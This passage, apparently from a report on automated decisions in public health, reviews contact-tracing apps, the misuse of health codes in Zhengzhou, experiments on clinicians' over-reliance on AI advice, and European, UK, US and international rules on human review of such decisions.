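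Anonymity therefore limited the app's authority more reliably than a rule would have. A government can amend a rule overnight, as Israel's changing legal basis shows, but ministers could not have enforced the app's notices without new software and users willing to install it. These notices count as recommendations on the five-level scale. No official reviewed them, but recipients could weigh them against what they knew about their own day.

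Advice can still have a large effect when millions of people receive it. In July 2021 infections rose while people were meeting more often, and notices surged. So many people stayed at home that employers complained of staff shortages. In August the government changed the app to look back over fewer days for the contacts of users who had tested positive without symptoms, but kept the same threshold for closeness. The shorter period reduced the number of notices per case, at the risk of missing some earlier exposures. As with the thresholds in outbreak surveillance, a central setting determined how many people received a notice, and users could not see the choice behind it.

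Wymant and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the app had prevented many cases, partly by comparing areas where many people used it with similar areas where fewer did. Such comparisons can mislead if people who install a health app are also more careful in other ways. The estimate still suggests that a notice can be useful even when people are free to ignore it.

### Reuse of the data and the red codes in Zhengzhou

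The Israeli programme itself reused a counter-terrorism tool, applying it to people who were ill or had been near someone who was. For a few weeks in spring 2020, emergency regulations also let the police check whether the phones of people in isolation were at the right address. The regulations lapsed in April, and the government shelved a bill to replace them.

The July law barred the Shin Bet from enforcing isolation. Oddly, the government later used this safeguard to defend blanket tracking. The government argued that if the service tracked only uncooperative patients, the public might see the tracking as enforcement. The argument has some force, since people who feared the Shin Bet might have avoided being tested.

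The audit found four incidents in which the Shin Bet broke its own rules or procedures in ways that could affect privacy. It also found that the service protected the data by keeping it on separate servers and limiting access to a few dozen employees. Golan, Bord and Satran surveyed 741 Israeli adults for *Who is following me?* (2022), and 48.4% agreed that the government used the data for purposes other than the pandemic. The survey measures distrust and is not evidence that such use took place. But distrust matters in an epidemic because contact tracers depend on people answering the phone and telling the truth.

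In June 2022, Chinese officials used the country's health codes to keep bank customers away from Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. The codes were green, yellow or red, and guards checked them at the entrances to stations, shops and offices. A red code barred its holder from most public places. The customers could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan, and officials turned their codes red when they travelled to Zhengzhou or tried to register there. They hoped to get their money back, and some intended to protest. They were not infected and had not been near anyone who was. The authorities later disciplined several of those responsible.

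In Zhengzhou, people chose the wrong result and the system carried it out. The usual form of human review would not have prevented this, and neither would better sensitivity or specificity, since the software had not misclassified healthy people as sick. The checkpoints made the wrong result easy to impose, because guards saw only the colour, with no reason attached, and could not tell a depositor from a patient.

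The Zhengzhou officials could not have turned depositors' codes red with the NHS app, because it kept no central list of users whose status they could change, and its result did not control entry to any place. A system that needs to identify people, as Israel's did, can't have that protection. It could still keep a permanent record of every manual change, including the official's name and the medical reason, and show the reason to the person affected. A depositor with a red code and no recorded test or exposure would then have had evidence for an appeal, provided the appeals office was independent of the officials who had changed the code. European data-protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but the decision in Zhengzhou was not automated.

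## Experiments on over-reliance by clinicians and public health staff

Most of the systems described so far depend on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers can't easily tell whether people catch them by observing a hospital or health department at work, because often nobody knows which advice was wrong. In an experiment, researchers know the correct answer and can deliberately include wrong advice. The participants in the experiments below were clinicians, most of them reading scans or written cases, so applying the results to outbreak surveillance requires some extrapolation.

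### How the experiments work

In the standard design, people judge some cases alone, some with correct advice and some with advice the researchers have deliberately made wrong. Researchers measure the harm by how far accuracy falls below the unaided level with wrong advice, and the benefit by how far it rises with correct advice. Some researchers ask for an answer, show the advice and then allow a revision, so they can see every change of mind. Others show the advice from the start and compare groups.

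Many experiments leave out part of this design. If nobody judges the cases without advice, low scores with wrong advice may partly reflect hard cases. Scoring can create a similar problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which residents (doctors in specialist training) read breast images. It counts a resident's response as automation bias when the response matches the software's wrong suggestion. That rule excludes unrelated mistakes, but some residents might have made the same mistake without the software.

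### Experiments up to 2023

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the early research. According to the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), the review covered 74 studies from health care, aviation and human-computer interaction, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a clinician who was wrong on 20% of cases without advice would be wrong on about 25% with wrong advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites the review as finding that clinicians gave up their own correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time.

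*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

In the best-known experiment with images, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

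| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. The AI's 30% error rate was also much higher than that of software in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The drop in accuracy is so large that hard cases probably don't explain all of it, but it isn't an estimate of what happens in a screening clinic.

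People may defer to any confident adviser, human or machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment that presented the same wrong advice as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Everyone judged two cases without a model's help, then three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had systematically biased. Half of the participants also saw explanations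 in the form of images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| Condition | Accuracy compared with the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations reduced the harm of the biased model by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so chance could account for the difference. The explanations did contain evidence of the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians either didn't notice the problem or didn't know how to interpret it.

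The loss from a biased prediction was about four times the gain from an ordinary one. If those two effects held in practice, the software would lower average accuracy once its bias affected more than about one patient in five:

break-even share of biased cases = 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%

Drift that affects one group of patients could therefore cancel much of a model's benefit, even if the model stayed just as accurate for everyone else.

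### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, and doctors can usually choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

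Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with unmodified recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

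In the trial, voluntary use and a 20-hour course did not prevent over-reliance. But no physicians worked without AI, so it is unclear whether those given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced over-reliance somewhat.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined how individual physicians changed their answers after seeing advice from an AI system. The system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, repeats the search if it finds too little evidence, and gives an answer with citations. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians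 changed 110 wrong answers to correct ones and 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Of those 23 changes, 17 followed wrong advice from CORA.

Physicians' trust in CORA depended heavily on the citations. When physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they judged that a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When physicians were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time if they judged that a source supported CORA's answer, and 92% of the time if they didn't.

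The last two figures come from 25 and 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly assign the citations, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, the result fits how people use references. It would be hard to correct by telling physicians to distrust citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support, compared with 65.8% of the others. A physician who relies on supporting sources will usually be right, but will be misled when a source seems to support a wrong answer.

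### Misses when the software flags nothing

The experiments above mostly tested errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Errors of omission matter at least as much in surveillance, because the software discards or downranks far more items than it flags.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked directly at these cancers less often and for less time. In some cases they apparently never examined the spot, rather than seeing something suspicious and dismissing it because the software hadn't flagged it.

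The study was small and included far more software errors than a normal clinic would see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also used a test set with an unusually large share of cancers. AI support lowered the readers' sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut their reading time by 38%.

That study also compared the radiologists' unaided readings with the original decisions on the same images in routine screening. The original decisions had much lower sensitivity and much higher specificity. The comparison is rough, but one plausible reason is that people report more suspicious findings when they expect to find many cancers. An experiment with many positive cases may therefore underestimate how often people miss events that are rare in their ordinary work.

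### Experiments with little over-reliance

Some experts resist wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked false findings that are easy to confuse with a real aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

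Each of these percentages comes from 30 readings, so the result for the experts could easily be far off. It also conflicts with the mammography experiment, in which the most experienced group was misled. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. An expert who knows the common look-alikes of an aneurysm may have a specific reason to reject a false finding, while a BI-RADS rating is more of a judgment on a scale, so a suggestion one step away can seem reasonable.

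*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found a low rate of automation bias. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice, and the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched sides to match the AI 67 times. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so automation bias occurred in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure did not change this rate but seemed to make the errors larger.

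The 7% is not directly comparable with the 35% of cases (17 of 48) in which dermatologists gave up a correct answer, because the two percentages have different denominators. The 7% counts harmful changes among all assessments, including those in which the advice was right or the expert was wrong from the start. By that measure, the dermatologists' rate was only 2.3% (17 of 736 decisions). Measuring how easily wrong advice sways people requires counting only the cases where they were right and the software was wrong. The share of all decisions measures total harm, which also depends on how often the software errs.

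The largest trial in Sánchez's review suggests that this total can be small in routine work. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had been overlooking many tumours, more cancers would have appeared between screening rounds, but these were no more frequent with AI (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76). Radiologists may still have missed some of the cancers that the software missed, but the overall effect was better detection with less work, which experiments with planted errors can't measure.

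### Rejecting correct advice

People can also ignore good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion. One common cause is a history of false alarms, which is why Delphi's reviewers gave up on alarms and hospital staff leave many sepsis alarms unanswered.

Chanda and colleagues' figures allow a comparison of the two failures in the same people:

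| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 decisions | 48 decisions: kept the right answer in 31, gave it up in 17 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 decisions: adopted the right answer in 110, did not in 61 |  44 decisions |

The physicians did not follow correct advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 17 times. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 82.6% for physicians using it. Accepting every answer would have raised the physicians' average score, but it would also have made them wrong in all 48 cases where they had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong.

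Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a wider gap with an older model. Fifty physicians worked through six complex written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The study did not test why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and others may have asked poor questions and never received the better answer.

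Later trials were more favourable to combining physicians with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh's group, in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which tested AI as a first opinion, before the physician's own, and as a second opinion afterwards. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

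These results suggest that adding a reviewer does not always make a system more accurate. The effect depends on whether the reviewer or the software is better at the task. Review is clearly worthwhile in outbreak surveillance, where most alarms are false. When the software is usually right, as in these tests, a reviewer is useful mainly for catching the mistakes that a person can recognise.

### Skill after the software is withdrawn

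Human review also assumes that reviewers stay good at the task. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator may be least prepared to take over when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to modern software.

Direct evidence in medicine is limited. Sánchez's review identified only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), of colonoscopy at four Polish centres. The centres had begun using software that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during the examination. The researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without the software in the three months before and after the centres introduced it.

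| | Colonoscopies without AI | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Doctors who had grown used to prompts may have searched less carefully without them. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period may also have contributed to the drop.

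Detection could fall without any loss of skill if the mix of patients changed. If doctors always found adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones, a drop in older patients' share of examinations from 67% before the software arrived to 37% afterwards would lower detection from 28.4% to 22.4%. Such a shift is possible because the study counted only examinations without the software, and centres may have begun using it for the patients they considered most at risk. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for measured differences between the periods and still found 31% lower odds of detection, but they could not adjust for differences the records didn't show. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss of skill would last.

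A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then test both groups without it. For now, the result is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't mean that patients were worse off overall. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, similar software raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was on. The possible loss matters when the software breaks down or can't recognise something.

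### Which remedies work

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice addresses anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that reviews the research on people, cites evidence that this step reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance evidently remains, since every dermatologist in the CORA study answered first and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. The step also takes time, and it only works if someone looks at the case before the software has filtered it out.

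Explanations of AI output have reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem. *AI Consilium* describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses shown, although some of the explanations contained errors. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a picture of what had influenced the model raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

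A measure of uncertainty is more promising if it varies from case to case. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the RSNA, the radiology society that published his experiment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a similar idea with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which came with wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models made by different developers.

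The physicians with ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that a warning attached to a particular answer can help. However, the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all the models had learned the same wrong fact, they could rate a wrong answer as reliable, giving physicians another reason to accept it. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which helped.

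General warnings and courses have weaker support. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Such a warning doesn't help clinicians decide which answers to doubt. The trained physicians in the Pakistani trial had the same problem. Training could still be useful if it covers the mistakes a specific system makes, but neither study tested that.

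Secretly inserting wrong advice into ordinary work would reveal over-reliance, but none of the trials above tested whether it would also reduce it. If a supervisor planted 20 wrong recommendations a month and a reviewer followed seven, the estimated rate of over-reliance would be 35%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. After a year of similar results, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The supervisor would have to reveal each test before anyone acted on the wrong advice, and frequent tests might make reviewers more alert than on a normal shift.

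A second reader is most useful if the two readings are independent. If two people each accept a wrong recommendation 35% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will accept it about 12% of the time. If the second person sees the same recommendation and knows that a colleague has already agreed, the figure could be much closer to 35%. The second reader should therefore judge the case without seeing the recommendation or the colleague's decision. That doubles the work, so a department could limit it to decisions with serious consequences and a random sample of the rest.

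### From clinicians to health departments

None of these experiments tested epidemiologists or health-department staff, and Sánchez's review covers only doctors. Even within medicine, the evidence comes from a handful of tasks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that nobody has run a comparable experiment with sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, and that its advice to them extrapolates from other kinds of imaging. Advice for outbreak analysts has to extrapolate further, from clinical work to disease surveillance.

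The results on wrong recommendations probably apply best to reports drafted by language models, because most drafts will be correct and reading the original takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, as it is for a BEACON editor who cannot read the source language. The CORA result suggests that a link to a news article could increase this deference if the editor sees that the article is about the right outbreak and doesn't check the number of deaths.

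The experiments used software that was right at least half of the time, so participants had good reason to trust it. By contrast, most outbreak alarms in a health department are false or unimportant, so the main danger is probably that staff reject a correct one. Reassuring labels carry the opposite risk, that staff accept a wrong one. The English classifier's "No-action" labels almost always matched the analysts' decisions, and someone who saw them every day could easily stop examining the data behind them, much as the breast-screening readers looked less at areas without a prompt.

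Public health work also has protections that the experiments lacked. An analyst may have a day to phone a local clinic, several people usually discuss an important signal, and the next day's data may correct a mistake. Radiologists in the experiments had only the image. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most trials of language models have used written cases instead of live consultations. But these protections apply only to signals that someone has decided to pursue.

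The evidence on loss of skill is too weak to predict what would happen to outbreak analysts. But analysts in England sometimes noticed things that had triggered no alarm, and they could lose that ability if software chose everything they saw. A department could measure this ability before giving software that role and again a year later.

An experiment on over-reliance could use England's archive of assessed alarms. Epidemiologists would judge a sample of them under three conditions: with no label from the classifier, with a correct label and with a wrong one. Only one in 1,089 archived alarms became an Alert, so if each participant judged 200 randomly chosen alarms, fewer than one in five participants would see an Alert. Researchers would have to include a much higher proportion of Alerts than analysts normally see, and participants who noticed would probably search harder than they do at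 work. An independent panel would also have to decide beforehand which alarms had been real outbreaks.

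## Laws and guidance on who must decide

Many laws deal with unreliable software by requiring a person to make or review the decision, even though experiments show that reviewers often accept wrong advice. No single law sets what health surveillance systems may decide. Data-protection law applies when a decision affects an identifiable person, and product-safety law applies when a company sells software for medical use. The International Health Regulations apply when a government learns of an outbreak that may cross borders. A system can fall under several of these rules or none.

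### Europe's restriction on automated decisions

The EU's main data-protection law is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the article is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

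There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. Such a law must also require appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors, but the court did not say how many errors are acceptable.

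The rule for health data is stricter. An automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent, or where a proportionate law permits it for reasons of "substantial public interest". Public health agencies usually process health data under a different clause, Article 9(2)(i), which covers public health purposes such as protection against cross-border threats. Article 22 does not accept that clause as a basis for automated decisions. An agency may therefore be allowed to collect test results and work out who was exposed, but not to let its software order those people to stay at home.

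Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to most outbreak detection. Software that closes an alarm about diarrhoea in one region makes no decision about a particular person. The same would be true if England's syndromic surveillance service let a classifier close thousands of alarms, even though a missed outbreak could harm many people.

### When a score counts as a decision

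*OQ v Land Hessen* arose after a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused a consumer's application when the score was too low, so calculating the score was itself a decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have no way to get an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one and the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

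This reasoning matters for health systems at the "flags or ranks" and "recommends" levels of the five-level scale. A recommendation that people almost always follow can legally count as a decision, even if someone else formally makes the final choice.

Most sepsis scores probably don't have that much influence. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in fewer than half of the TREWS alarms they evaluated, and most SCREEN patients with hidden alarms started new antibiotics anyway. A ranked list of patients that is too long for the nurses to finish would be a stronger example of such influence.

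Israel's phone tracking had a structure similar to SCHUFA's. The Shin Bet identified the contacts, and the health ministry sent the orders. In an EU country, an agency could not avoid Article 22 simply by dividing the work this way. A security service might still fall outside the GDPR, which does not cover national security activities.

The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong enough. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a system would not show that reliance is strong enough, since reviewers may agree simply because the system's outputs are right.

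### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have confirmed that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That change would matter more to lenders than to health departments, because health departments do not issue isolation orders under contracts.

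National governments seem to have rejected the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the changes appeared to be missing from an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), published in November, mentions no change to the article. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the European Parliament still had to agree its position before negotiations could begin. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

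### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

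Awareness is a modest safeguard, because doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when given flawed advice. The Act has a stronger rule for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, but no equivalent for medical alarms. Under that rule, at least two competent people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

A health system can be high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it before sale. This probably covers most software that predicts sepsis. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes prioritising emergency patients, dispatching ambulances and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for health care.

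Outbreak detection is not on the list, so software that counts fevers by region or drafts reports from the news would usually fall outside Article 14, even if it discarded reports without human review. Some detection methods may not count as AI, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The SCREEN trial's simple alarm would probably be excluded.

Article 14 does not yet bind these systems. The Council adopted amendments on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The amendments postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

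### The United Kingdom's looser general rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions. Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists the new provisions as in force from 5 February 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) explains that organisations may now generally make automated decisions if they provide safeguards, unless the decision involves sensitive types of data.

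Under Article 22B of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, a significant decision based even partly on health data can be fully automated only in two cases. In the first, the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. In the second, the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and a substantial public interest also justifies it. For most health surveillance, the UK rule is therefore about as strict as the European one.

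Article 22B also bans full automation when an organisation relies on a new legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests", which include responding to emergencies. A private company that used this basis to process personal data during an epidemic could not let software alone make significant decisions about people.

The UK text is clearer than the EU's about token review. It treats a decision as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", which would presumably cover orders that an official approves unread. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying when involvement is or isn't meaningful. They could require proper checks or declare that a brief look is enough.

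When full automation is allowed, the organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These rights do not require anyone to check the decision before it takes effect, so someone who has to isolate may have been at home for a day before an official looks at the case. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, explains the restrictions on sensitive data but has no procedure for outbreaks.

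 The ICO may still change the draft before adopting it.

### When American clinical software avoids device regulation

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The main federal control on clinical software is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) power to regulate medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria:

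1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

In practice, the fourth criterion gives developers an incentive to leave the decision to a clinician who can check the reasoning. This is difficult with a sepsis alarm, because the clinician has little time to check the reasoning before acting.

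The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion, which tests what counts as a recommendation. The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, and lawyers disagree about the effect. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes the revision as a loosening, because the FDA removed its discussion of urgency and automation bias from that criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that urgency now appears under the fourth criterion and concludes that the overall approach is the same.

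Covington's reading is more convincing for sepsis alarms, because software must meet every criterion to be exempt. The move could still help a developer who can show that a nurse has time to review the basis for an alarm. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the agency has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review notes that at least one passage still applies the old approach. *Clinical decision support* (2026), on the DocNotes blog, interprets the guidance as keeping software that detects sepsis from real-time data under device regulation.

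Device regulation does not always require a human decision. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without human approval. To avoid regulation, a developer must leave a professional able to judge the software's recommendation. A developer who accepts regulation can seek approval for a device that acts alone, if the evidence supports it. The evidence for sepsis software that started antibiotics automatically would have to cover the patients treated because of false alarms.

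### International rules for outbreaks

The International Health Regulations leave the decision to report an outbreak to governments. Under the decision instrument in Annex 2, a country must notify WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: a serious public health impact, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The country must do so within 24 hours of completing its assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox, require notification after a single case.

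In WHO's cholera example, the many deaths and the unusual location would be enough for a notification. A statistical alarm can help answer the second question, whether an event is unusual, but an unusual count does not show that the event is serious and is little help in predicting how other governments will react. Software could suggest answers to all four questions, but the government would remain responsible for the notification.

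WHO's 2017 guidelines on the ethics of public health surveillance mainly cover data collection and use. They state that agencies sometimes need names, and that people may have a duty to contribute data if suitable protections exist. They also advise agencies not to share identifiable data with bodies likely to use it against individuals or for purposes unrelated to public health. The use of health codes against bank customers in Zhengzhou conflicted with that advice.

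WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health recommends that people remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. Its later guidance on large multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, warns about automation bias. Neither WHO's ethics guidelines nor its AI guidance is legally binding.

### An automatic order to isolate

Suppose a health ministry's software finds that Anna's phone was near an infected person's phone for 20 minutes. Before any official sees the match, the software texts her an order to stay at home for ten days or pay a fine.

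Under the GDPR, the order to Anna is an automated decision with legal effects. It also uses health data, because it depends on another person's test result and implies that Anna may be infected. There is no contract, and consent is not a realistic basis for a compulsory order. The ministry therefore needs a law that authorises automatic orders, serves a substantial public interest and is proportionate. The law must also let Anna have a person review the order.

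An objection procedure like Israel's would meet part of this requirement, but it would not make the order proportionate if the software often mistook upstairs neighbours for close contacts. The ministry would have to show it had taken suitable steps to reduce such errors, and a court could ask why a tracer had not phoned Anna before the order became binding.

| Rules | Effect on Anna's automatic order |
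|---|---|
| GDPR | Prohibited without a specific law and safeguards |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply |
| UK data-protection law | Needs legal authority, a substantial public interest and safeguards |
| FDA device rules | Probably not relevant, since the order neither diagnoses nor treats her |
| International Health Regulations | Annex 2 covers reports to WHO, not orders to individuals |

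Oddly, Article 14 of the AI Act would probably require human oversight for a sepsis alarm that a nurse can ignore, but probably not for software that confines people to their homes. In Europe, Anna's protection would come mainly from the GDPR and the law that authorised the order.

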